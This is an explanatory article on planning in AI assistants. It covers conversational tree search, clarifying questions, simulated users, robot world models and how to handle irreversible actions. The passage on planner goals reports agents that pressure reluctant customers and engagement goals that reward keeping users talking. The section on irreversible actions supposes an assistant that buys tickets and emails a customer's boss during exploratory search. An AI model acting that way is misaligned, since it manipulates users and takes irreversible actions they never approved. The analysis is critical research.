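Even paid human raters can be poor stand-ins for real users. Before the live test, raters held 200 conversations with each planner. They gave their lowest average rating, 5.17, to the planner that real users later liked best, and their highest, 6.53, to the one that did worst with real users, who criticised it 27% more often than the old version. Cohen and colleagues suspect that raters judge each reply on its own. The raters' favourite used a discount of 0.8, so a reward ten steps away kept 11% of its value, compared with 60% for the users' favourite, which used 0.95.

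### SCOPE: planning without writing out the dialogue

Google's planner needed training on thousands of rated conversations about a single subject. A language model can play the user on any subject without such training, but it is slow because it must write both sides of every imagined dialogue. Chen and colleagues found that one rollout in Monte Carlo tree search took an average of 16.6 seconds with a small model, Llama 3 8B. They cite an earlier planner, GDP-Zero, that needed 740 seconds of search per turn to plan reasonably well.

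Their system, SCOPE, imagines how the meaning of the conversation will change without generating any words:

1. An embedding model converts the conversation into a list of 4,096 numbers, which represents a point in a space of meanings. Conversations with similar meanings are close together.
2. Before deployment, two models learn from a large set of real chats. One predicts how the assistant's next reply will move the point, and the other predicts how the user's answer will move it. Each consists of several networks that give different predictions, because users don't always react in the same way.
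3. A reward model gives every point a value. The reward for a turn is the value after it minus the value before it.
4. During a conversation, the language model writes five candidate replies. SCOPE converts them to points, runs tree search from there, and sends the reply with the highest estimated value.

A SCOPE rollout takes 0.18 seconds, so SCOPE can finish about 17 in three seconds. The ordinary method can't finish even one in that time.

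Chen and colleagues tried two goals, getting the user to write more and keeping the conversation harmless. On 100 everyday conversation openings, users wrote 148 more tokens over five turns when the assistant planned for three seconds per turn than when it picked replies at random. Compared with random replies, users wrote 37 more tokens when the assistant used a language model to look one turn ahead, and 72 fewer when it always sent the longest reply. Looking more than about four turns ahead didn't help further.

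SCOPE with one second of planning also beat ordinary tree search with 70 seconds, so Chen and colleagues describe it as 70 times faster. But ordinary tree search can complete only about four rollouts in 70 seconds, fewer than the number of candidate replies. The comparison therefore shows that ordinary tree search is too slow for live conversation, but not which method would choose better replies with plenty of time. Another language model played the user in all these tests, so we don't know whether people would respond the same way.

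Two other methods avoid the delay. The planner in *Uncertainty as a Planning Signal* (2026) predicts the user's answer by looking up the properties of the remaining options, which needs no language model. *Preference Tree Optimization* (2026) does the lookahead in advance and trains the assistant on the results, so that it can learn to choose better replies without searching during the conversation.

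### Following a company's procedure

A customer-service agent has to do some things in a fixed order, such as checking a caller's identity before changing an account. *ChatSOP* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2025) builds this order into the search. Before the conversation, a language model drafts a standard operating procedure as a graph. Its nodes are agent actions, such as "verify identity", and customer states, such as "indecisive", and its links show which may follow which. During the conversation, tree search explores the next two levels of the graph. It also explores actions the language model proposes, so the agent can leave the procedure to answer an unexpected question.

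They tested it on Chinese dialogues covering tasks such as activating a bank card. GPT-4o wrote the dialogues and people corrected them. The table shows how often each agent chose the same next action as the reference dialogue:

| Model | Step-by-step reasoning | With the procedure in its prompt | With procedure and search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.6% | 82.1% | 86.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 48.6% | 63.2% | 76.5% |
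| Llama 3 70B | 65.4% | 52.2% | 78.4% |

For GPT-4o, the strongest model, most of the improvement came from the written procedure. Llama 3 70B got worse with the procedure in its prompt and improved only with search. Even with search, GPT-4o matched the reference at every turn in only 46.3% of dialogues, though some of the choices that differed from the reference may also have been reasonable.

The scorer's formula combines two measures, whether an action is logical and whether the imagined conversation reaches its goal. But Li and colleagues set the weight between them to 1, which removes the second measure. The search therefore favoured logical next steps, and its results provide little evidence about planning towards a distant goal.

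With Llama 3 70B, search raised the share of conversations that reached their goal from 22% to 41%, but it also raised the cost per turn from about 5 cents to 46 cents and the time per turn from 2.6 to 19.5 seconds. Few callers would wait that long for every reply.

### When is a question worth the delay?

A procedure can require an identity check, but it can't determine whether to ask the flight customer if she still wants to travel. Suppose the airline offers no holds. With the earlier figures, buying the seat at once is worth $400 on average. If the customer could answer instantly, the assistant would buy only if she said yes, which is worth 0.8 × $600 = $480 on average. Her answer is therefore worth $80, because it removes a 20% chance of wasting $400.

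The delay costs more than that. It carries a 40% chance of losing the seat, which costs 0.4 × $480 = $192 on average, so buying scored higher than asking.

A faster answer could change this. Suppose the 40% risk applies to a wait of one hour, the seat is equally likely to go at any minute while it remains free, and interrupting the customer costs her the equivalent of $5. If she takes *t* minutes to answer, then:

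value of asking = 480 × 0.6^(*t*/60) − 5

Asking is worth more than $400 if she answers within about 20 minutes. If she usually replies within five minutes, asking is worth about $455, so the assistant should ask.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give the general rule. If *V* is the expected value of the best available action, *y* is a possible answer and *c* is the cost of asking, then:

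net value of a question = Σ P(*y*) · *V*(after hearing *y*) − *V*(now) − *c*

The assistant asks the question with the highest net value, or acts without asking if no question has a net value above zero. A question has no value if every answer would lead to the same action. For example, if only one seat is left, asking whether the customer prefers a window or an aisle would teach the assistant something about her but wouldn't change which seat it books.

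Many assistants instead ask a question whenever their confidence falls below a fixed threshold. This method doesn't account for the stakes, and engineers have to adjust the threshold for every task. Dong and colleagues compared the two approaches in guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and shopping. Their rule did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty for asking a question.

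*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) adds that the user may correct the assistant afterwards. If the airline gave full refunds for 24 hours, buying at once would be worth 0.8 × 600 + 0.2 × 0 = $480, the same as asking first and getting an instant answer. The assistant could then buy the seat and tell the customer, provided she would notice the message in time to cancel.

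On a set of household tasks, the method satisfied 56–59% of the user's preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, while asking roughly a fifth as many questions. It also did better than always asking. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions when set to reason more, so more reasoning doesn't by itself make an assistant better at checking what the user wants.

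### When one model plays both sides

All of these calculations depend on predicting what the user will do. In NRPA-GD, a planner from the 2026 AAAI conference, the same language model plays the assistant and the user. Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in *A General Highly Accurate Online Planning Method Integrating Large Language Models*, start with a short list of conversational moves, such as asking a question or making a suggestion. Each move has a weight, and a higher weight makes it more likely to be chosen. The program imagines complete conversations, finds the best one so far, and changes the weights after each imagined conversation:

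- weight of a move in the best conversation: + α · (1 − its current probability)
- weight of every other move: − α · its current probability

With three equally likely moves and α = 1, one update raises the chosen move's probability from 33% to 58%. The program repeats this update for every move in the best conversation, so later rollouts choose those moves more often. At level 1, it simulates up to ten conversations. At level 2, it runs the whole level-1 procedure up to ten times, using the best result of each run to improve the weights for the next.

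With ChatGPT, NRPA-GD reached its goal in 100% of test conversations in emotional support, language tutoring and haggling. The best earlier planner had reached 97–99%. A model with only 0.6 billion parameters also reached 100% in tutoring and haggling at level 2, but could not finish the emotional-support conversations within the turn limit.

These scores are better evidence about the simulated users than about the planner. At level 2, tutoring took an average of 1.03 turns, so nearly every simulated student succeeded after a single reply, and real students are rarely that easy to teach. A planner that tests replies on the same model that plays the user can also find wording that gets that model to agree, even if it wouldn't persuade a person.

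A language model also judged some of the results. On a task of persuading people to donate to charity, it chose level 2's replies over ChatGPT's 77% of the time. Wang and colleagues noticed bias in such judgements and added human judges, who generally preferred level 2 to level 1. The human judges compared only those two versions, so their judgements don't show whether either is better than ChatGPT or the earlier planners. NRPA-GD is also far too slow for a live conversation. Its reported run times on the donation task were 239 seconds at level 1 and 1,039 seconds at level 2.

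### How closely simulated users resemble real ones

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators, all playing the customer in the same 165 airline and shopping tasks. The same agent served both groups, and it succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. The simulators gave more information at the start and complained less when something went wrong. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short and 49% were polite, compared with 29% and 15% of people's messages.

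More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers, and prompting was not an easy fix. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini how real customers differ, some of its habits became more realistic, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. People scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

The people in that study were also acting out assigned tasks, and someone told to book a flight won't decide against it halfway through. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. At several points in a sample of these conversations, a simulator read the messages so far and wrote the customer's next one. A language model then classified the real and simulated messages.

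The simulator was fairly accurate for customers who eventually paid. For those who didn't, 25% of real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones. Where a real customer wrote "Busy", the simulated one asked about the price. The difference was greatest after a sales pitch, when 45% of real customers seemed to be considering the offer, compared with 75% of simulated ones. After a neutral question, the two percentages were almost the same.

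This kind of error is especially bad for a planner. A simulator that is optimistic mainly about sales pitches will make the planner choose more of them, whereas equal optimism about every reply would leave the ranking of replies unchanged.

Chen also told the simulator that it could be impatient or uninterested. This made it resist more whichever customer it played, so it became more accurate about people who didn't buy and less accurate about those who did. The study covers one service in one country and uses a language model as the classifier, but the pattern held when Chen changed either the classifier or the model that played the customer.

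*Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared simulated users with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulators were least accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. They made the agent look better than it was on moderately difficult tasks, but worse on the hardest ones. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) tested 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks and found that they missed much of the variety in real users' behaviour. Combining two simulators with different strengths was a first step towards covering more of it.

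In *AutoSim* (2026), a study of people searching for information, the basic simulator wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. But its judgements of which results were relevant ranked search systems in nearly the same order as human assessors' judgements did. Training the simulator closed a gap in behaviour that prompting had not closed. A company with enough real conversations could therefore probably build a better simulator by training one than by prompting a general model.

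Nguyen-Hien and colleagues simulated the user with different models for planning and testing. This keeps the planner from exploiting the quirks of one simulated user, but it helps less if both models simulate users who are too cooperative in the same way.

### What the planner is trying to achieve

A planner with the wrong goal would be unsafe even if it simulated users perfectly. SCOPE's first goal was to make users write more, which the paper treats as a sign of engagement and a source of revenue, since many providers charge by the token. Users also asked more questions, 3.31 per conversation compared with 2.99 for random replies. But a customer whose problem remains unsolved also writes more and asks more questions. The flight assistant would score well on this goal by keeping its customer talking, even if the last seat sold in the meantime.

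The problem also appears in haggling, in a milder form. NRPA-GD's stated reward is 1 for reaching a deal, minus 0.001 for each turn, regardless of price. With ChatGPT, the deeper search closed deals faster but on worse terms for the buyer it represented. If the seller wanted $100 and the buyer wanted to pay $60, the average price would have risen from about $75 to $79. The terms also worsened with one of the three other models tested and improved slightly with the other two.

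Some goals directly reward an agent for pressuring the user. In one of ChatSOP's examples, an agent invites a customer to an event at a golf club, and he replies that he will think about it. The reference answer is to keep trying to persuade him. ChatSOP presents its planner as better than a simpler agent because the planner keeps trying, while the simpler agent politely ends the call. A company could reasonably prefer the polite agent, and Chen's results suggest that simulated customers would make the pushy one look more effective than it is.

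The same lookahead can steer a conversation away from harm. In the SCOPE paper, Chen and colleagues give an example with two replies that a safety classifier considers harmless. One mentions vaping, which could lead the user to bring up drugs, so the planner chooses the other. A filter that checks one reply at a time can't make that distinction. In their tests, planning for three seconds before each reply improved safety by 41 points on their scale over choosing replies at random, while choosing the reply that looked safest on its own improved it by 18 points.

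These users were again simulated, and a heavily moderated simulator can also avoid things that a real person may say. For this reason, Chen and colleagues chose a model with little moderation to play the user in their tests. If a planner used a more restrained model, its simulations might never include the user bringing up drugs, and it would then have no reason to avoid the reply about vaping.

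## Assistants with a body, and planning against the clock

Slow planning makes a conversation awkward but usually doesn't change the situation, whereas the physical world keeps changing while the assistant plans. Suppose the flight customer has her new ticket and is walking through the airport in smart glasses when her gate changes. If the assistant takes ten seconds to plan the best route, she may already have passed the corridor it tells her to take.

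An embodied assistant is one with a visual, wearable or physical form, such as glasses. *Embodied AI Agents* (Fung, Bachrach and colleagues, 2025) sets out Meta's proposal for three kinds. Avatars speak, gesture and show facial expressions on a screen or in virtual reality. Wearables see and hear what the user does, and mostly act by telling or showing her what to do next. Robots move things themselves.

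All three need perception (images, sound and, for robots, touch) and memory. A model's weights store what it learned in training but stay fixed afterwards. Its working memory holds the current session and grows with every minute, and an external database keeps past sessions without compressing them. None of these suits glasses that record all day, so Fung and colleagues want to develop an episodic memory that compresses experience and grows more slowly than the recording.

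The proposal also splits the world model in two. A physical world model predicts what actions do to objects, while a mental world model represents the user's goals, beliefs, intentions and emotions. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI*, give the example of a user who wrongly believes that a cup is in the drawer. A robot that knows only where the cup really is can't predict that she will open the drawer. In simplified form, the two models estimate:

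- physical: P(next state | state, agent's action)
- mental: P(next state | state, agent's action, other people's actions)

People act on what they remember and have noticed, which an agent can't observe directly, so it needs a model of their beliefs to predict what they will do. The user simulators used to plan conversations are a limited version of such a model. Most tests of the ability to track beliefs use static text, so they provide little evidence of how well an assistant would track a person's beliefs while she moves around a kitchen.

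### Should a planner predict words, pixels or something else?

Fung and colleagues argue that models trained to predict the next word or pixel are inefficient planners because they reproduce a lot of detail and can still miss what matters for the decision. A robot reaching for a cup has to predict where the cup will be, but not every reflection on the glaze. They prefer a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which Yann LeCun proposed in 2022. An encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, called a representation, and the world model predicts the next representation instead of the next image.

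They support this with low benchmark scores. *WorldPrediction* (2025) shows a model the situation before and after a change and asks which of several videos shows the action that explains it. The best models were right 57% of the time, and 38% when they had to pick a sequence of actions in the right order. People solved both tasks perfectly, but this may be partly because the researchers had used people to filter the questions.

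Models were better at recognising what somebody wants. *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents* (2025) used 29 hours of recordings from 348 people whose goals the researchers knew. Given a list of possible goals, the best model chose correctly 84% of the time, compared with 93% for people. When models had to write the goal themselves, as an assistant would, they produced a relevant one only 55% of the time.

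These scores are from 2025, and newer models may do better. The scores show that the models tested planned poorly, but not that predicting words or pixels was the reason.

One argument for language models is that words leave out detail too. "The drawer is open" describes a change in a kitchen without specifying how every pixel looks. Language models also have general knowledge, for example that somebody may have to empty the dishwasher before loading it, and a customer can read their plans and object to them. Meta's own planner for longer tasks, the Vision Language World Model, works in words. It learns from unlabelled video to describe actions and the states they lead to, then compares candidate plans. Fung and colleagues report that its success rate was 20% higher, in relative terms, than that of methods that prompt an existing model, and that people preferred the plans it made after comparing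 several.

The inefficiency argument is much stronger against planning in pixels than against planning in words. Words work well for planning a meal but poorly for specifying how many centimetres to move a gripper, so a robot could reasonably use words for plans that last minutes and learned representations for individual movements.

### How a robot plans towards a picture

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a Meta system that plans movements this way. Its encoder first learned from ordinary video. The researchers then trained a predictor on about 62 hours of robot-arm video, so that it learned how each movement changes the representation. To plan, the system does the following:

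1. It encodes the current camera image and a picture of the goal, such as a cup in its new place.
2. It samples hundreds of possible action sequences at random. Each action moves or turns the gripper, or opens or closes it.
3. For each sequence, it predicts the representation at the end.
4. It measures how far each predicted ending is from the goal's representation.
5. It keeps the sequences that end nearest the goal, samples new ones around their average, and repeats this several times.
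6. The robot carries out the first action, takes a new image and starts again.

In symbols, with *z* for the current representation and *z*_goal for the goal's:

chosen sequence = the actions *a*₁ … *a*_T with the smallest |predicted(*z*, *a*₁ … *a*_T) − *z*_goal|

This is the same loop that WebDreamer runs on websites, with distance to a picture as the scorer. The researchers tested it in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, with ten attempts per task in each. For comparison they used Octo, a model that learned to copy demonstrations:

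| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

V-JEPA 2 did better at placing objects than at grasping them, even though placing should be harder. It got two intermediate pictures for the placing tasks, one of the object in the gripper and one of the object near its destination, which probably helped.

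V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds to plan each action. Cosmos, a model that generates video, took four minutes using the same planning method with a tenth as many action sequences, so V-JEPA 2 evaluated each sequence about 150 times faster. This speed difference is good evidence for Meta's argument about pixels. The results are weaker evidence that Cosmos predicts badly, because although it never placed an object successfully, it also searched far fewer sequences. Searching as many as V-JEPA 2 did would have taken Cosmos about 40 minutes per action.

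*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, October 2026) scaled the method up to a predictor with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15,000 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. The system plans five steps ahead, evaluating 4,096 action sequences in each of 10 to 15 rounds. The robot then carries out two actions before replanning. Planning takes several seconds even when split across many processors, so Zholus and colleagues don't consider it real-time.

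On a real robot arm, with 30 attempts per task and only one picture of the final result, the largest model grasped an object 67% of the time, lifted it and kept it up 50% of the time, and placed it correctly 27% of the time. The smallest model, with 22 million parameters, succeeded at grasping 30% of the time, lifting 2%, and placing 17%. Size clearly helped with lifting but helped less reliably with placing, where a 2-billion-parameter model outperformed the largest one with 31%.

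Zholus and colleagues also tried π0.5, a vision-language-action model, which turns a camera image and a written instruction directly into a movement. It succeeded in 5% of attempts at grasping, 0% at lifting and 53% at placing. They warn against comparing these figures directly, because π0.5 got its goal in words and had extra training on data from this type of robot setup. They suspect it failed at lifting because the word "lift" is rare in that data, which consists mostly of picking and placing.

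The researchers made the goal pictures by running a preset motion and putting the object in position by hand. A customer would find it much easier to give an instruction than a picture, because they can't photograph a tidy kitchen, for example, before the robot has tidied it.

Looking further ahead helped here when the model had been trained for it. In one simulated task, a kitchen appliance stood between the gripper and its target, so the gripper could not move straight to it. When the models were trained to predict only two steps from their own predictions, larger ones did not reliably beat smaller ones. After training with ten steps and sharper images, the larger models learned to go around the appliance, while those below 300 million parameters stayed stuck behind it.

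### When the world does not wait

The objects on the table still stayed where they were while these robots' planner worked, and the controller waited for each movement to finish before it accepted the next. A 16-second delay therefore slowed the researchers down but did not make the plan invalid.

With a moving target, a plan goes out of date roughly when:

speed of the target × delay > error the action can tolerate

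Suppose a cup slides along a tray at 10 cm per second and the gripper can be off by up to 2 cm and still grasp it. The plan must be ready within 0.2 seconds. If planning took 16 seconds, the gripper would reach for a point 1.6 metres behind the cup, unless the world model had predicted where the cup would be by then.

*Fast-JEPA* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how time spent planning affects performance in four simulated tasks: pushing a block, reaching with an arm, moving a cube and getting from one room to another. In one set of tests, the target or the doorway moved while the planner was working. In another, planning and acting together had to finish before a deadline. None of the planners had extra training for these conditions.

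| Planner | Time per plan, original tasks | Original tasks | Moving target or doorway | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 730 ms | 82.4% | 1.8% | 12.3% |
| INTACT with extra search | 127 ms | 96.3% | 35.3% | 58.8% |
| INTACT | 26 ms | 95.6% | 56.3% | 75.3% |
| Fast-JEPA | 11 ms | 96.5% | 73.8% | 87.7% |

The two INTACT rows are the most useful because they compare versions of one method. Extra search raised the score by less than a point on the original tasks and lowered it by 21 points when things moved. A company that tested only the original tasks would choose the version that does much worse in a changing environment.

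Fast-JEPA's lead probably came from better plans as well as faster planning. Zhang and colleagues also tested every planner with the same delays, from 0 to 800 milliseconds, during which the simulated robot continued with its previous plan. Fast-JEPA still did best at every delay on three of the four tasks. Longer delays sharply reduced success at reaching and at moving the cube, but reduced it more gradually at pushing, so no single delay limit suits every job. The team that designed Fast-JEPA also designed the tests, and nobody has yet repeated them on a real robot.

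Fast-JEPA saves time in two ways. A trained model first proposes one complete plan, and the search only tries variations on it. The world model then predicts the end of each variation directly from the real image, without predicting every step in between. With *N* sequences per round, *I* rounds and *H* steps, the number of predictions falls:

from (*N* × *I* + 1) × *H* to *N* × *I* + *H*

Predicting the end directly takes 1,005 predictions for 100 sequences, ten rounds and five steps, compared with 5,005 for a step-by-step search. In the tests, this cut planning time from 20.5 to 10.8 milliseconds without lowering the success rate.

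Most of the success came from the quick proposal, which alone succeeded 93.8% of the time and took 5.5 milliseconds. Search without it succeeded 68.2% of the time, and the two together succeeded 96.3% of the time. This supports a common design in which a fast policy always has an action ready and a slower search improves it if there is time. *LeWAM* (2026) trains a single model to do both, so that it can act directly or evaluate sampled actions first.

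Robots need a still faster layer of control underneath. Fung and colleagues expect learned world models to be too large to run more than about 20 times a second, so they leave the forces at each joint to conventional controllers. Any reflex that stops the arm when it touches somebody would also have to run in this layer, because a planner that needs several seconds would react too late.

### Talking at the same time, and staying quiet

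People who type press send when they have finished, but an assistant listening to speech has to guess from a pause. Suppose the later flight costs $400, and the flight customer says, "Book the later flight," stops for a second, and adds, "unless it's over $300." An assistant that treats the pause as the end of her turn buys the ticket. One that always waits two seconds avoids this mistake but slows every exchange.

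The assistant can instead keep listening while it speaks or prepares to act, and decide several times a second whether to speak, continue, stop or stay silent. It can start looking up the seat during the pause, since that is easy to abandon, and hold back the payment until it is clearer that she has finished.

Meta's avatar models do part of this. They take in both people's speech, and optionally video of the user, and generate gestures for listening as well as speaking. Meta built them on more than 4,000 hours of conversations between pairs of people. Evaluators watch two versions side by side and say which they prefer on points such as turn-taking and listening. These ratings measure how natural an avatar seems, but not how long the assistant takes to reply or how often it cuts people off, which a company would also need to know.

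In 2025, Fung and colleagues still counted real-time response and turn-taking among the unsolved problems for even the most advanced speech systems. An assistant in a pair of glasses also has to work out which remarks are meant for it, because the wearer talks to it and to the people around her in the same voice. If she tells a friend, "I should just book the later one," the assistant shouldn't treat that as an instruction.

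An assistant that may act unasked faces a similar choice all day, and usually the right action is to do nothing. Let *p* be the chance that it has guessed the wearer's goal correctly, *b* the benefit of a useful offer and *c* the cost of a useless one. Then:

value of speaking up = *p* × *b* − (1 − *p*) × *c*

Suppose *p*, the chance that an offer is useful, equals the 55% from the goal benchmark. Suppose also that a useful offer saves the wearer 60 seconds, a useless one wastes 20 seconds, and staying quiet has no effect. Speaking up then saves her 24 seconds on average. If she is talking to somebody and a useless interruption wastes two minutes, speaking up loses her 21 seconds on average, so the assistant should stay quiet. If watching a little longer would raise *p* to 80%, the same interruption would save her 24 seconds on average, provided that the offer still came in time to be useful.

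The 55% figure is probably too optimistic for this purpose. Every recording in the benchmark had a goal to find, but a real day includes long periods when the wearer wants no help. An assistant that is good at guessing goals can still be bad at judging when to help, which Fung and colleagues treat as a separate skill. OpenAI avoids much of the harm from bad guesses by giving a Dot read-only access when it works without being asked.

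### Failures that come with a body

A planner that misperceives an object starts every prediction from the wrong state. In Minimal Video Pairs, a test described by Fung and colleagues, models answer the same question about two nearly identical videos that have different answers. The best models scored 40.2%, compared with 92.9% for people and 25% for guessing. Changes in the surroundings can also make a robot less reliable. In *La-JEPA* (2026), a robot policy succeeded 95.2% of the time in clean test scenes but only 56.5% of the time in randomized ones. Camera position matters too, because V-JEPA 2 has to infer from the image which way a movement will go. Its developers tried several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked for all their experiments. A customer who puts the camera somewhere else may get a robot that performs much worse than it did in the demonstration.

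A robot can hurt people or break things when it touches them. V-JEPA 2 and RoboJEPA score a plan only by how closely its predicted end state matches the goal picture, so a path that knocks somebody's hand aside can score as well as one that goes around it. *V-JEPA 2* limits each movement to about 13 cm because larger movements were rare in the training data, not to prevent harm. Engineers can add a penalty for predicted collisions, but it helps only as far as the predictions are right, as the flawed scorers on the simulated robot arm showed. A touch sensor measures force directly, even when the robot's hand hides the object, but only once contact has begun.

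Success rates can hide this kind of damage. Zholus and colleagues count an object as correctly placed if it ends up at the target, however many times the robot dropped it on the way. That is a reasonable way to measure planning, but it doesn't show whether a customer could trust the robot with fragile objects such as wine glasses.

Companies also have no standard safety score to look up. Fung and colleagues noted in 2025 that no large public benchmark tested general-purpose robots in many real environments. Laboratories ran small tests that others could rarely reproduce, and simulation results for handling objects did not reliably predict results on real robots.

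Wearables and home robots also record people who never agreed to it. Fung and colleagues suggest encrypting the data and storing it on the device. This protects the data if somebody steals the device, but it doesn't stop the device from recording bystanders. Training a shared model without collecting the raw recordings is not fully private either, because an attacker can sometimes reconstruct data from the updates each device sends. Adding noise to the updates gives better protection but may make the model less accurate.

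A human-like form creates a subtler risk, which is that users may trust the assistant too much. Fung and colleagues list greater trust among the main purposes of giving an assistant a body, and cite research in which people related better to an avatar that showed emotion than to a faceless chatbot with the same abilities. They also warn that people overestimate what human-like agents can do. The human-like form produces both effects without making the assistant's planner more accurate. The flight customer might carefully read a written request to spend $400, yet immediately approve the same request from a friendly avatar. If an assistant relies on its users to catch bad plans, its developer should measure how many they catch with the avatar switched on.

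## Actions that cannot be undone

A planner that tries its options for real must be able to undo each one. A chess program takes the move back. On their test websites, Koh and colleagues reset the site and repeated the actions that led to the earlier page. An assistant working in a customer's account can do neither. Suppose the flight assistant buys the later flight, backs up and buys a morning flight instead, then backs up again and emails the customer's boss to say she will join tomorrow's meeting by video. If the search settles on the morning flight, the customer still has a second ticket and a $400 charge, and her boss still expects her to join by video. Discarded branches can also interfere with later ones. If the assistant places a hold on the last seat in one branch, the flight may appear full when it tries the next.

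Gu and colleagues point out that a single site such as Amazon has many actions that cannot be undone, including placing an order, creating an account and changing privacy settings. Their planner predicts the results of actions instead of trying them, so the actions it rejects have no effect on the site. It still has to carry out the action it chooses, and if its prediction was wrong, that action may be impossible to undo.

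### Sorting actions by how hard they are to undo

Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, give the example of an agent that books a holiday. It can cancel the flight reservation for a full refund and the hotel for a fee, but it can't take back the confirmation email. Adding actions that only read information gives four kinds:

| Kind | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Is everything the same as if the agent had done nothing? | Looking up free seats |
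| Reversible | Can the agent restore the earlier situation completely, using actions it is allowed to take? | Moving a private calendar entry |
| Reversible at a cost | Can it restore the situation except for some money, time or a lost opportunity? | Booking a hotel that charges for cancellation |
| Irreversible | Does something important remain that no later action can remove? | Buying a non-refundable ticket |

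Some actions are hard to classify as reversible or irreversible. A customer can undo the purchase of a refundable ticket only until the refund period ends. Even before then, the refund may take days to arrive, and another fare that the customer passed up may be gone by that time. The assistant can cancel an email while it waits in an outbox. Once somebody has read it, the assistant can send a correction but can't make the reader forget the first message. Since the assistant usually can't tell whether anybody has read an email, it should treat every sent email as irreversible. Even opening an unread message can have a lasting effect, because the mail program may mark it as read and the customer may then miss it.

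Because these categories depend on timing and circumstances, a fixed label for each tool is not always enough. *POLAR* (2026) calculates a graded reversibility score for each action, along with its likely side effects, so that a person or program can inspect both before the agent acts. The scorer in WebATLAS also accounts for whether the agent could recover from an action, and Cheng and colleagues give orders that are hard to cancel as an example of what to avoid. But recoverability is only one of several factors in the score, so a large expected benefit could presumably outweigh it.

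### Snapshots and copies

Resetting a site and replaying earlier actions works only if the agent controls the site. On a live service, replaying can make things worse by repeating an action that already went through.

A snapshot saves the state of a computer so that the agent can return to it. A fork makes a separate copy, so that two branches can run without affecting each other. Copying everything would be slow, so most recent systems store only what changes. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a file system that creates a branch in under 350 microseconds, whether the folder holds a hundred files or ten thousand. Saving a branch's changes takes less than a millisecond if they are small and about two milliseconds if they total a megabyte. Once one branch saves its changes, the system invalidates the others. The file system restores only files, so discarding a branch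 doesn't reverse any messages it sent or calls it made to websites.

Restoring files is often not enough even on one computer, because an agent may also have started programs, changed terminal settings and logged in to services. *StateFork* (2026), from DAPLab at Columbia University, compares three kinds of snapshot by running the same Monte Carlo tree search with each on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. With snapshots of files alone, the search did about as well as 20 separate attempts at each task, which solved under 30% of the tasks in more than two hours. Snapshots of files and memory did worse, partly because they were slow and partly because the missing terminal session confused the agent. The laboratory's own system, Waypoint, saves files, memory and the terminal session. It matched the result of the 20 attempts in under ten minutes and went on to solve more tasks. An incomplete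 snapshot can therefore be worse than a simpler one, because the agent continues from a state that never existed.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Planarian*, measured how much time their system takes to save the state of files and running programs after every tool call. It added 1% to the total time on system-administration tasks and less than 3% on software-building tasks, compared with 20% and 59% for full copies. The system does part of the saving in the background while the language model writes its next step. The time the model spends writing also explains why a tree search with full copies took only 9% longer than one with Planarian, so faster saving matters less when the model is slow.

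These figures come from replaying recorded tool calls, so they measure the overhead of snapshots but not how well an agent uses them. In a separate test, an agent could return to earlier points in three games. It scored 15 times as high as an agent without snapshots in Mario, and 1.4 times as high in Flappy Bird and a simplified Minecraft. Part of that gain probably came from the pauses for snapshots, since an agent that took snapshots but never went back also scored higher.

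### Transactions and compensating actions

The assistant can't take a snapshot of the airline's records because they are on the airline's computers. If it can change a database there, it may be able to use a transaction, which is a group of changes that the database applies together or not at all. Until the transaction commits, the assistant can cancel it, and none of the changes will remain.

A transaction covers only the database that runs it, so cancelling a reservation record doesn't refund a card or withdraw an email. A transaction may also lock records while it is open. Databases are designed for programs that finish in milliseconds, but an agent may stop to think or ask a question. In one of Atomix's tests, a lock on the whole job made every other agent wait about 700 milliseconds for each call to a language model. An airline is unlikely to let assistants lock its last seat for free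 while they decide whether to book it, so it has a good reason to charge for a hold.

A compensating action offsets a change that has already taken effect. The method dates from 1987, when Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described long jobs as "sagas", in which each step has a matching action to undo it. If the job fails, the program runs those actions in reverse order. A travel agent might cancel the rental car, then the hotel, then the flight. The customer would still have to pay the hotel's cancellation fee, and anyone who had received the itinerary would need to know it was wrong.

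Planarian uses this method for changes to remote databases. Before changing a row, it saves the old version, and it records which rows are new. To undo the changes, it restores the old rows and deletes the new ones. It rejects any request it can't reverse. The method added 3% to the total time on 50 database tasks. Guo and colleagues have built it only for SQL databases, and it assumes that nobody else is changing the same data. If the customer corrected her phone number after the assistant had edited it, a rollback could erase her correction. A forked copy also can't use the remote database unless the database supports branches, so parallel branches are mostly limited to the agent's own computer.

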